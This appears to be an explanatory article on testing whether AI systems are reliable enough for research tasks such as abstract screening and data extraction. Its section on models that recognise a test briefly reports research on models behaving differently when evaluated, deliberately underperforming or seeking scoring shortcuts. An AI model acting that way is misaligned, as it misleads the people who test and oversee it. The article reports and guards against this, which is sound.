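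The answers about checking are more relevant to reliability. Hall reports that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. But the time spent checking doesn't show how often the output was wrong. A scientist might check for a long time because the system makes many mistakes, or because a single mistake would have serious consequences. A scientist who hardly checks may have a reliable system or may be missing its errors.

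About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. These answers are easier to believe than their estimates of hours saved, because scientists can see their own backlog but have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI.

Survey answers also depend on how the questions are worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the questions asked about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both could be accurate, because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An interactive chart that once took a week may now take an hour but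 add little to the project.

Some respondents also seem to have exaggerated. Seven gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts could be heavily overrepresented. METR adds that most of the relevant experiments involved older AI tools than the surveys did, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the experimental and survey results comes from people overestimating.

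Records of people's behaviour avoid some of these problems. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

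This suggests that scientists don't accept everything AI gives them, and that they check work more closely when it is difficult for people. That is reasonable when mistakes in such work have worse consequences. But how hard a task is for people doesn't reliably predict where AI fails, so scientists may be paying too little attention to routine steps such as reading a value off a graph. Chat records can't show whether they are, because checking an answer against the original paper leaves no trace in ChatGPT.

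### What personal experience is worth

Personal experience is good evidence of what a system can do and of some ways it can fail. A researcher who has seen it misread three tables from scanned papers has learned about an important kind of failure that may not appear in any benchmark. Experience is much weaker evidence of how often the system fails, because users only count the mistakes they notice.

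In the earlier screening example, a user who reads only the 60 flagged abstracts will find all 15 false alarms and none of the 5 missed studies. Even after a year, the user could estimate the system's precision well but not its recall.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken impression. The developers in the first METR trial did about 15 tasks each, some with AI and some without, but their average estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20%. They might have learned more if they had seen their results as they went along. Researchers can get this kind of feedback by writing down how likely they think an answer is to be right before they check it. After a few dozen answers, they can tell how good their estimates are, provided they check a random selection and not just the answers that look suspicious.

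It isn't clear that training helps people judge when to trust AI. In the consultants' experiment, the overview of prompting slightly improved the quality of the shoe work, but consultants who received it did worse on the brand case than those given only GPT-4 (60% correct against 70.6%). If the overview had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance a little under one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that the training did harm. But there is no sign that the overview helped people recognise a task GPT-4 would get wrong, perhaps because it taught them how to get more out of the model and not when to doubt it. Training that showed people the model's mistakes on their own kind of work might do better.

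Knowing about other people's overconfidence may make users more cautious. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR's best guess is that its staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth. But they may also have overcorrected, or do work where AI helps less. Nobody measured their actual gains, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

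The system could also display its confidence next to each answer, though none of these trials tested this. It could only help if the system's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were not consistently better at this. Polished wrong answers are already persuasive, and a high confidence score could make them more so. A proper trial would show the scores to a random half of users and count both the wrong answers users accept and the right answers they reject. Counting only the accepted wrong answers would favour a display that made people distrust everything.

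## How to test a system on one research task

The most direct way for a research team to find out whether to rely on a system is to run a validation study, which tests the system on a sample of the real task against a pass threshold set in advance. Governments have begun to publish advice on this. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer grades. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. Neither document is aimed at a research team with a single task, but much of the advice applies to tasks like abstract screening.

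### Define the task and the cost of each error

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the system must work under, and evidence from those conditions. For screening, the team might write that the system reads titles and abstracts in English or German, applies five inclusion criteria, and answers "include" or "exclude". Any decision that differs from the experts' final decision counts as a failure, as does any refusal or timeout. Without a written definition, the team may be tempted to decide after a bad result that the difficult records were never part of the task.

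What to measure, and how good the result has to be, depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are relevant and the system excludes about 940. Rechecking the excluded records by hand, at a minute each, takes almost 16 hours. If the team would spend six hours to avoid missing one relevant record, the recheck is worthwhile only if it recovers more than about 2.6 relevant records (940 minutes divided by 360). The team can therefore skip the recheck if the system's recall is above about 95%, meaning it misses fewer than 2.6 of the 50. If the team would spend twelve hours to avoid missing one, the threshold would be about 97%.

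This calculation assumes that people would find every study the system missed. If they would find only 80%, the recheck is worth less and the threshold drops to about 93.5%. The team therefore needs to measure a human baseline on the same records and against the same reference standard, under normal working conditions. A 95% threshold is too high if the team's reviewers find 85% of relevant studies and are the only alternative, and it may be too low if they find 99%.

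Using the same records for people and the system also makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this for pairs of models. Some records are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the team subtracts one score from the other on each record. If the two sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, using the same records halves the variance of the estimated difference.

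The team should write down the threshold, the sample size and the analysis before it sees any results. Otherwise, it may accept a system that scores 92% even if it would have required a higher score beforehand.

### Fix the system and tune it on separate records

A validation result applies to a whole system, so the team needs to record the model version, provider, prompt, reasoning effort, other settings, tools, scaffold and checking steps. The International Network warns that providers of the same model may run it with materially different capabilities, for instance by compressing it or limiting how much text it can take in. The team should also keep every input and output so that it can investigate failures.

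Before the team freezes the system's configuration, it should adjust the prompts, tools and settings to get good performance, which is called elicitation. Elicitation has to use different records from the final test, and the International Network calls failing to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose a system has a true recall of 95% whatever the prompt, and must find all of 59 relevant records to pass. Each prompt then has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team tried 20 prompts on the same records and the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed. Real prompts tend to fail on the same records, so the actual chance would be lower, but the best of the 20 scores would still overstate the system's performance.

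As a starting point, the International Network suggests looking at two to five items by hand, using 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final test. It adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. A team that has to show high recall will probably need most of its labelled records for the final test.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, unless the system will also run at that temperature in actual use. If a system gets a record right on 40% of runs at its normal setting, a temperature of zero may reduce the variation between runs by making it wrong every time.

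### Sample the real workload

The final test should use a random sample of the records the system will handle, because scores on easier or tidier records don't show how well it will do on these. Someone has to label every record in the sample, including those the system excludes, because any studies it missed will be among them. Using recent records whose correct labels nobody has published reduces the risk that the system saw the answers in training.

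A random sample may contain very few examples of a rare kind of record. If one record in ten is in German, 59 relevant records will include only about six German ones. The team can add more German records, but it then has to weight the results to match the real workload. Suppose the system's recall is 97% on English records and 80% on German ones. Its overall recall is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 80%, or 95.3%. If the team tested equal numbers of each and took a plain average, it would get 88.5%. The team should also report the German result separately, because a good overall figure can hide poor recall on German records.

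Records that share a source provide less information than the same number of independent records. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this with 100 school mathematics problems built from templates. Across repeated draws, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignored the grouping, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

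The usual correction is to divide the number of items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is how strongly results from the same source resemble each other (0 for not at all, 1 for perfectly). Suppose a team tests data extraction on ten values from each of ten papers, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 100 values give about as much information as 27 independent ones. Taking two values from each of 50 papers would be better, because the design effect would fall to 1.3 and the 100 values would give about as much information as 77 independent ones.

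ρ varies greatly between tasks. It was about 0.74 for Qiu's mathematics templates but typically only 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software project. A small pilot can estimate ρ, but the estimate will be rough if the pilot has only a few sources.

### How many records to label

Suppose the threshold is a recall of 95% and the team wants to be 95% confident that the system meets it. This means that a system with a recall of 95% or less should have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the true recall is 95%, the chance of finding all n relevant records is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the system passes if it finds all of 59 relevant records. If the team wants to allow one miss, it needs 93 relevant records, because the chance of at most one miss is

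0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.05.

Only relevant records count towards these totals. If 5% of records are relevant, the team will need to label about 1,180 on average to find 59. It can keep labelling until it has 59, because this stopping point doesn't depend on how the system performs.

| Misses allowed | Relevant records needed | Records to label if 5% are relevant | Chance that a system with 98% recall passes |
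|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 44% |
| 5 | 208 | 4,160 | 76% |

As the last column shows, the smallest test protects the team from a bad system but also rejects most systems that are well above the threshold. For a threshold of 99% recall, the smallest test needs 299 relevant records with no misses, which means labelling about 5,980 records.

If a system misses one record out of 59, the team can't just add 34 more and apply the rule for 93. A system with 95% recall would then have about a 7.5% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5%. The team can use a two-stage test if it plans the test in advance and applies a stricter rule at each stage.

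Whether a validation study is worth doing depends on how many records the system will screen. If two experts each label 1,180 records at a minute per record, the work takes about 39 hours in total. At that rate, one person can screen a thousand abstracts in 17 hours, so a team with a single small review should probably do the screening itself. The study makes more sense for a review with 20,000 records, or for a group that will use the same system on many similar reviews.

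### Confidence intervals for small samples

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. The simplest method assumes that estimates follow a bell curve and calculates the 95% interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method works badly with small samples, especially when nearly every answer is right.

| Method | 57 of 59 found | 59 of 59 found |
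|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 92.0% to 101.2% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 88.5% to 99.1% | 93.9% to 100% |
| Exact | 88.3% to 99.6% | 93.9% to 100% |

The normal approximation can produce a confidence interval for recall that extends above 100%, which is impossible. After a perfect score, it implies that the system can never fail, because it estimates the spread from the observed rate, and a sample without misses has no spread.

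The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, comes directly from the binomial formula. Its lower end for 57 out of 59 is the true recall at which a result that good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval still uses a bell curve, but with the spread that each possible true rate would produce. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of items and z = 1.96, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

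*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these methods on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals and considers exact ones wider than necessary. For a pass mark, though, the extra width is an advantage if wrongly approving a system would have serious consequences.

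The rule above uses a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% at the lower end. After 59 successes out of 59, that limit is just over 95%. Standard software usually gives two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit for the same result is 93.9%.

The right interval also depends on what the team wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a team has labelled every record in a project, the system's recall on that project is uncertain only because results vary between runs. If the team wants to use the system on next year's records, the interval also has to account for which records happened to be in the sample. Most teams need this second, wider interval.

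### Repeat runs and vary the wording

Repeated runs show which errors happen every time and which happen only sometimes, but they don't increase the number of records tested. Suppose a system screens the same 20 abstracts correctly in all five runs. Counting the results as 100 independent successes gives a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit of 97% for its accuracy, while counting them as 20 gives 86%. The second figure is the safe one, because a system that always fails on German abstracts could pass all 100 trials if the 20 abstracts were all in English.

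Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Running each question several times reduces only the second part. If question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four runs halve it, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. Extra runs are still worthwhile when they cost pennies and each label takes an expert several minutes, but they don't replace adding more records.

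Two tasks with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs and between questions. NIST found that a set of language models scored about 83% on both a task with simple data tables and a task about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, results for the same question varied less between runs, but the questions varied more in difficulty. Someone using a model to read tables would therefore gain more from finding out which tables to avoid, while someone using it to check arguments would gain more from running it several times.

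The team has to decide in advance how to count repeated runs. If the system will screen each record once, the first run should determine whether the system passes. If it will screen each record three times and take a majority vote, the team should test the result of the vote, because the vote is part of the system.

Rabanser and colleagues used five runs and five paraphrases of the instructions, and a team could reasonably do the same. Sensitivity to wording matters less if everyone will use the same saved prompt. If people will type their own requests, the test should use requests that several team members wrote independently.

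### Build the reference standard

Two experts should label the sample separately and without seeing the system's answers, and a third should settle their disagreements. Experts who see an answer first may be inclined to agree with it, and working separately makes them more likely to notice unclear criteria.

Even excellent experts make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more as systems improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, got 49 of them right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the reference solutions.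 In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

This is a general problem with testing very good systems. If a system is wrong on 2% of items and the reference standard is wrong on another 4%, two-thirds of the system's apparent errors are errors in the reference standard. The problem is especially serious when a test allows no misses, because a perfect system would fail if a single irrelevant study were labelled as relevant.

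(Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on the full set. If the 50 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% Wilson interval for Astra's score is 89.5% to 99.6%, so the result doesn't establish that it is right 98% of the time.)

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly these errors can distort a score. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader marked P/(3√6) wrong because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. After the corrections, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rose from 47% to 79% on one benchmark and from 61% to 87% on another. Faulty tasks also occur outside physics, as in the airline tasks in τ-bench.

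These increases may be overstated. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every answer from the model, and then removed the faulty ones. This kind of review can raise the model's score but can't lower it, because it never checks the answers that the grader accepted. The researchers point out that the model often solved the faulty questions correctly, so removing them didn't just discard its failures.

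A research team can avoid this bias by having experts review every disagreement between the system and the reference standard, along with a random sample of the agreements. The reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the system. The agreements need checking because the system and the original experts can make the same mistake. This is more likely if those experts used AI, as some of the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* did when solving their problems.

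### When another AI system does the grading

A computer can easily compare "include" with "exclude", but not judge a written summary of a paper. Many evaluators use a language model as the grader, and its errors bias the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe these errors with two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the share of answers that the grader accepts will on average be

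p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

In their example, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system with a true accuracy of 50% scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 87%. The grader's errors raise the scores of weak systems and lower those of strong ones, so the gap between these two shrinks from 45 points to 27.

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that statisticians originally developed for medical tests:

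θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the stronger system, (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.95, as it should be. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. The formula cannot be used if q₀ + q₁ = 1, because the grader then accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

To use the correction, the team has to estimate q₁ and q₀ by having people grade some of the same answers, which can take more human work than the AI grader saves. Suppose the true accuracy is 95% and the team wants an interval 10 percentage points wide. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the team would need about 700 human-graded answers, half right and half wrong, to use the grader in the example, even if that grader graded an unlimited number of answers. If the team ignored the AI grader and had people grade a random sample, roughly 75 answers would be enough. Using a grader that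 is 98% accurate on both right and wrong answers would reduce the 700 to about 60. Lee and colleagues reduce the number further by choosing how many right and wrong answers to check, but an AI grader still has to be very accurate to save much work in testing a highly reliable system.

It is often better to change the task so that it doesn't need an AI grader. Chandra and colleagues added specific values to problems whose answers are normally formulas, so that a computer could compare the numbers. A team testing summaries could similarly ask for the sample size, the main outcome and the direction of the effect as separate fields. This works only if the fields cover what the team cares about, since a summary can have every number right and still misrepresent the paper.

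### Models that recognise a test

A test result may not carry over to real use if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model in each of the three companies' model families was the best at distinguishing them.

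This could bias a result in either direction. A model might deliberately do badly, or it might look for a shortcut because it realises its answers are being graded. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing models' awareness of being tested altered safety-relevant behaviour, by amounts and in directions that differed between models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing statements of awareness in the reasoning of openly available models had at most small effects on their answers.

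The concern is greatest in safety testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. There is less reason to expect a large effect in routine research tasks, and the team can easily guard against one by mixing the test records into ordinary batches, with the same prompt and format and no mention of a test, so that the system has little to distinguish them by.

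### What a failed test shows

If a system repeatedly succeeds on new, representative records, it almost certainly has the ability the task requires. The main other explanations are that it had access to the answers or exploited a flaw in the scoring, and the team can check for both. A failure has many more possible explanations, including an unsuitable prompt, low reasoning effort, a missing tool, a refusal, a faulty provider or a mistake in the reference standard. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4's failures in esoteric programming languages mostly disappeared once it could run and debug its programs.

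A model may therefore be able to do the task even if the system fails the test, but the team shouldn't rely on the system it tested. Before giving up, the team can read some of the failures, fix whatever seems to have caused them, and test the revised system on new records. It should set a maximum number of retests in advance, because a team that keeps trying will eventually pass by luck.

### Use on high-confidence cases only

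A system that fails on the whole workload may still be reliable on part of it. The team can accept answers when the system's stated confidence is above some threshold and send the rest to people. Whether this works depends on discrimination, which is how well the system's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Two systems that each answer 900 of 1,000 cases correctly can differ in discrimination.

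| | Good discrimination | No discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers above the threshold | 720 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Wrong answers above the threshold | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Cases left for people | 270 | 200 |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 98.6% | 90% |

With good discrimination, the team hands over 73% of the work and removes nine-tenths of the errors. But a system can be well calibrated on average and still have no discrimination, in which case the accepted answers are no more accurate than the whole set. The team therefore has to measure discrimination on its own task. It should choose the threshold on the tuning records and then test it on new ones.

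The team also needs a large enough sample of accepted cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of them are wrong, it would need 299 accepted cases with no errors. Even a 1% error rate may be too high for screening. If the system confidently excludes 940 records and 1% of those decisions are wrong, it misses about nine of the 50 relevant studies, for a recall of 81%. The team should therefore set the threshold by recall rather than by the accuracy of the accepted decisions.

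Pan and colleagues recommend counting a referral to a person as a success when the system recognises that it can't support an answer. This is sensible for judging whether the system behaves safely, but a system that referred every case would get a perfect score. The team should therefore report both the share of cases the system answers and its accuracy on those cases.

### Decide how much to delegate

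Full delegation is reasonable if the lower confidence limit for the whole workload is above the threshold and the result holds across runs and wordings. If the system passes only on English records, or only on high-confidence ones, the team can delegate those records and handle the rest itself. The team needs a clear rule for identifying them before it knows the right answers. If it noticed the pattern only in the results, it also needs to test the subset separately on new records.

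If the system doesn't pass on any useful subset, delegating the task and checking the results may still save time. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to extract a value from a paper and four minutes to check one, and the system gets 20% of values wrong. Checking every value and redoing the wrong ones takes an average of 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 minutes per value, which saves 40% of the time. If checking takes nine minutes because it means reading most of the paper, the average is eleven minutes, and the team is better off doing the work itself. This assumes the checker catches every error, which the team can test by planting known errors among the values and counting how many the checker finds.

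## Evidence on literature review

A systematic review has five main stages: searching databases, screening the records, extracting data from the studies that qualify, appraising their quality, and synthesising the results. Losses compound across stages. If a search finds 90% of the relevant studies and screening keeps 83% of those, only about 75% reach extraction. A team therefore needs evidence about each stage it wants to hand to an AI system.

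Such evidence has been scarce. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers had used an automation tool. Respondents often abandoned the tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

### Searching

Search tools such as Elicit and Undermind take a question in ordinary language and carry out the search. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a compilation of published studies, Elicit had higher precision than the searches behind completed reviews but lower recall, and its results varied when people repeated a search. This is fine for someone who wants a few good papers quickly, but a systematic review needs nearly every relevant study, and screening can't recover one the search missed.

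RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), guidance for people who produce reviews, makes the same distinction. Its table of recommendations lists these tools as acceptable for getting an early sense of the literature, but not for formal evidence retrieval. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews in health care, reproduces the table.

### Screening a difficult review

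*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) is the most informative recent screening study. The review was about how people find meaning in each other's gaze. Applying its criteria required judgment, because a paper can use eye tracking without examining what a look means socially, or examine that meaning without using the word "gaze".

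After removing duplicates, the team had 5,291 records. The review lead discarded 4,160 on the title alone, which left 1,131 for the test. The lead screened all of them, and four trained psychology students each screened a separate share. The researchers then ran ChatGPT and Gemini models on the same records seven times in March 2026, through the ordinary web interfaces. Some runs used files of about 100 records, some used all 1,131 at once, and one used groups of ten. Every screener could mark an abstract "unclear", which kept it for full-text reading.

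The lead later read the available full texts and judged 316 studies eligible.

| Who screened | Recall | Records kept for full-text reading |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 82.9% | 42.2% |
| Four students | 82.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.4, same procedure repeated | 82.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of ten | 79.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 66.8% | 34.6% |
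| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 77.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 66.1% | 59.0% |

With files of about 100 records, GPT-5.4 did as well as the human screeners and left a similar amount of full-text reading. When it received all the records at once, it missed a third of the eligible studies. The model, date and interface weren't varied independently, so the results don't establish that file size caused the difference. Still, a team that relied on the result from the smaller files and uploaded its whole spreadsheet could have missed a similar share of eligible studies.

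The two GPT-5.4 runs that followed the same procedure had almost identical totals and agreed on 91.7% of records. They differed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies. The first run kept 14 of these that the second rejected, and the second kept 15 that the first rejected. Both missed another 40. The second run therefore recovered about a quarter of the 55 eligible studies that the first missed. Most misses were consistent, so rerunning the model helps only a little.

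### Why these recall figures are too high

The number of eligible studies among the 1,131 records is unknown, so the recall figures are based only on those the team confirmed. The team retrieved a paper only if at least one of four screeners kept it: the lead, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run with files of about 100 records, or Gemini 3 with the same files. All four rejected 209 records, so nobody read those papers. The team could not obtain another 63 papers.

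If any of the 209 are eligible, all four screeners missed them, and the calculation doesn't count them. The lead kept 262 of the 316 known eligible studies. If the 209 included 20 more, the lead's true recall would be 262 out of 336, or 78%. Figalová and colleagues have some evidence that the 209 might include eligible studies. The later run in groups of ten kept 13 of them, and a second look at the abstracts showed that two of those 13 should have gone forward to full-text reading.

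The overlap between the studies kept by the lead and by the students gives a rough estimate of the total number of eligible studies. The lead kept 212 of the 260 eligible studies that the students kept, or about 82%. If the lead was equally likely to keep every eligible study, the 262 the lead found would be about 82% of the total. That would put the total at about 321, only five more than the 316 known. The real number is probably higher, because when one reader misses an abstract's relevance, others tend to miss it too.

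This problem is worse in studies that use one group's decisions as the reference standard. If the reference here had been the eligible studies that the lead kept, the lead would have scored 100% and GPT-5.4 82%, although the two found almost the same number of eligible studies. To estimate what everyone missed, a team has to read a random sample of the records that every screener rejected.

### What people and models gain from each other

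Two people usually screen each abstract in a review because each misses things the other catches. A team can do the same with one person and a model, keeping any record that either one selects.

| Combination | Eligible studies kept (of 316) | Full texts to read | Extra full texts per extra eligible study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | 262 | 477 | |
| Lead and students | 310 | 647 | 3.5 |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 648 | 3.8 |
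| Lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 310 | 762 | 5.9 |

The lead and GPT-5.4 together found three fewer studies than the lead and the students. The students spent about 27 hours on screening, while the researchers estimate that a GPT-5.4 run took 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention. Replacing the students with GPT-5.4 therefore saved about nine hours per missed study, which is worthwhile if the team would spend less than that to avoid missing one. The difference of three could easily be chance. The lead also knew the subject unusually well, and without the lead, the students and GPT-5.4 together found only 296 studies.

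Two GPT-5.4 runs together found 276, or 87%. This is better than one run but well short of a person and a model together, presumably because a model's second run misses most of what its first run missed.

The models also found six eligible studies that a purely human process would have lost. The lead and the students both rejected these studies, but at least two model runs kept each one.

### Why other studies report near-perfect recall

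Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, had GPT-5 read full papers for three orthopaedic reviews. It included 9 of 9 eligible papers in the first review and 14 of 15 in each of the other two. The two human reviewers disagreed about seven papers in total, and GPT-5's decision matched the senior reviewer's final decision on all seven.

These samples are too small to establish near-perfect recall. A system with a true recall of 82% would find at least 14 of 15 papers about 22% of the time. The study's confidence intervals run from 66% to 100% for the first review and from 68% to 99.8% for the other two.

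GPT-5 had also screened the papers' titles and abstracts, so any eligible paper it rejected at that stage was not in the full-text test. When GPT-5 and both people agreed on a paper, the researchers assumed they were right. Both choices could make the count of missed papers too low, but not too high.

The orthopaedic reviews had much clearer criteria than the gaze review. One required studies to report infections five years after ankle replacement, and a paper either reports these or doesn't. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.96 between the human reviewers for two of the three topics and 0.65 for the third. In the gaze review, it was 0.45 between the lead and the students. They disagreed about which papers to include, so a model couldn't match all of them.

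*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on more material, using five medical reviews with 18 to 68 eligible studies each. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a recall of 90% to 100%, and Qwen 2.5 had 77% to 89%. The prompts told the models to assume that a criterion was met unless the abstract clearly contradicted it.

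That instruction probably matters more than the age of the model. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of only 67.5% for the newer Llama 3.3 and 80% for Llama 4 Scout, using a prompt that counted a paper as relevant only if it met all three criteria. The topics differed too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

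Another problem is that Wang and colleagues' test sample of 150 records probably wasn't representative, although they describe it as random. In the sample, 53% of records were relevant, but only 390 of the full 1,888 (21%) went on to full-text review. A random sample would be very unlikely to differ that much unless the screening lost most of the relevant papers. The difference especially affects precision. Llama 4 Scout's precision was 89% on the sample, but would be about 64% if only a fifth of records were relevant and its error rates stayed the same.

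The likely explanations for the high figures here are clear criteria, a bias towards inclusion, few eligible papers and incomplete checking of the papers everyone rejected. Tuning prompts on the test records often inflates scores, but neither study did this. Looareesuwan and colleagues refined their prompts on five example papers per review and left those out of the test, and Vivekanantha and colleagues wrote theirs in advance and didn't change them. A team with a broad or interpretive question should expect results closer to those of the gaze review.

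### Extracting data

People are not very accurate at extraction either. Tahmasebi and colleagues estimate that around 15% of human-extracted items contain errors, most of them minor.

How well AI extracts data from papers depends heavily on which field it is filling in. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on filling in 21 fields for each of 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. Human reviewers had spent about a year on the same job, with two per paper and a third to settle disagreements. Each model run cost less than $10. GPT-5 scored 82% on average against the human data, and GPT-4.1 scored 78%.

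| Field | GPT-5 against human data | GPT-5 against GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper follows a standard documentation protocol | 98% | 99% |
| Whether the simulation covers a specific region | 94% | 86% |
| Whether the code is available | 87% | 89% |
| Whether the paper reports uncertainty | 83% | 83% |
| Which kinds of model evaluation the authors did | 71% | 62% |
| The authors' main disciplines | 60% | 67% |
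| The authors' sub-disciplines | 37% | 49% |

Fields where the model had to tick every option that applied were the hardest. GPT-5 averaged 66% on them, compared with 84% on single-choice fields and 85% on free text, though the free-text average isn't strictly comparable because the scoring was more forgiving. Both models scored 100% on whether the authors stated the simulation's purpose, but the answer was "yes" for all 536 papers, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done as well.

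Some of the models' apparent errors are probably errors in the human data, since pairs of reviewers agreed only 74% of the time before the third reviewer stepped in. Cinar and colleagues suggest comparing the models' answers to decide what to check. If both models give the same answer and it differs from the human entry, the human entry may be wrong. If the models give different answers, at least one of them is unreliable on that field.

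Extracting numbers for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, is a harder test. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies about the treatment of sepsis. For background information, such as the study design and the participants, 82% to 92% of entries had no error. For outcomes, such as the number of deaths in each group, 28% to 81% of entries had no error. Part of this gap comes from the grading, because a background entry needed only about 80% of its content to be right to count as error-free, while outcome numbers had to be exact.

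Across three sessions, each model gave consistent outcome entries only 45% to 66% of the time. Current models are presumably better at all of this, but the kinds of error are still instructive. The table combines the three models' errors in the first session, with the standard prompt.

| Kind of error | Background | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The paper gives the information, but the model left it out | 45% | 89% |
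| The model took the wrong information from the paper | 39% | 7% |
| The model invented it | 9% | 2% |
| Other | 7% | 2% |

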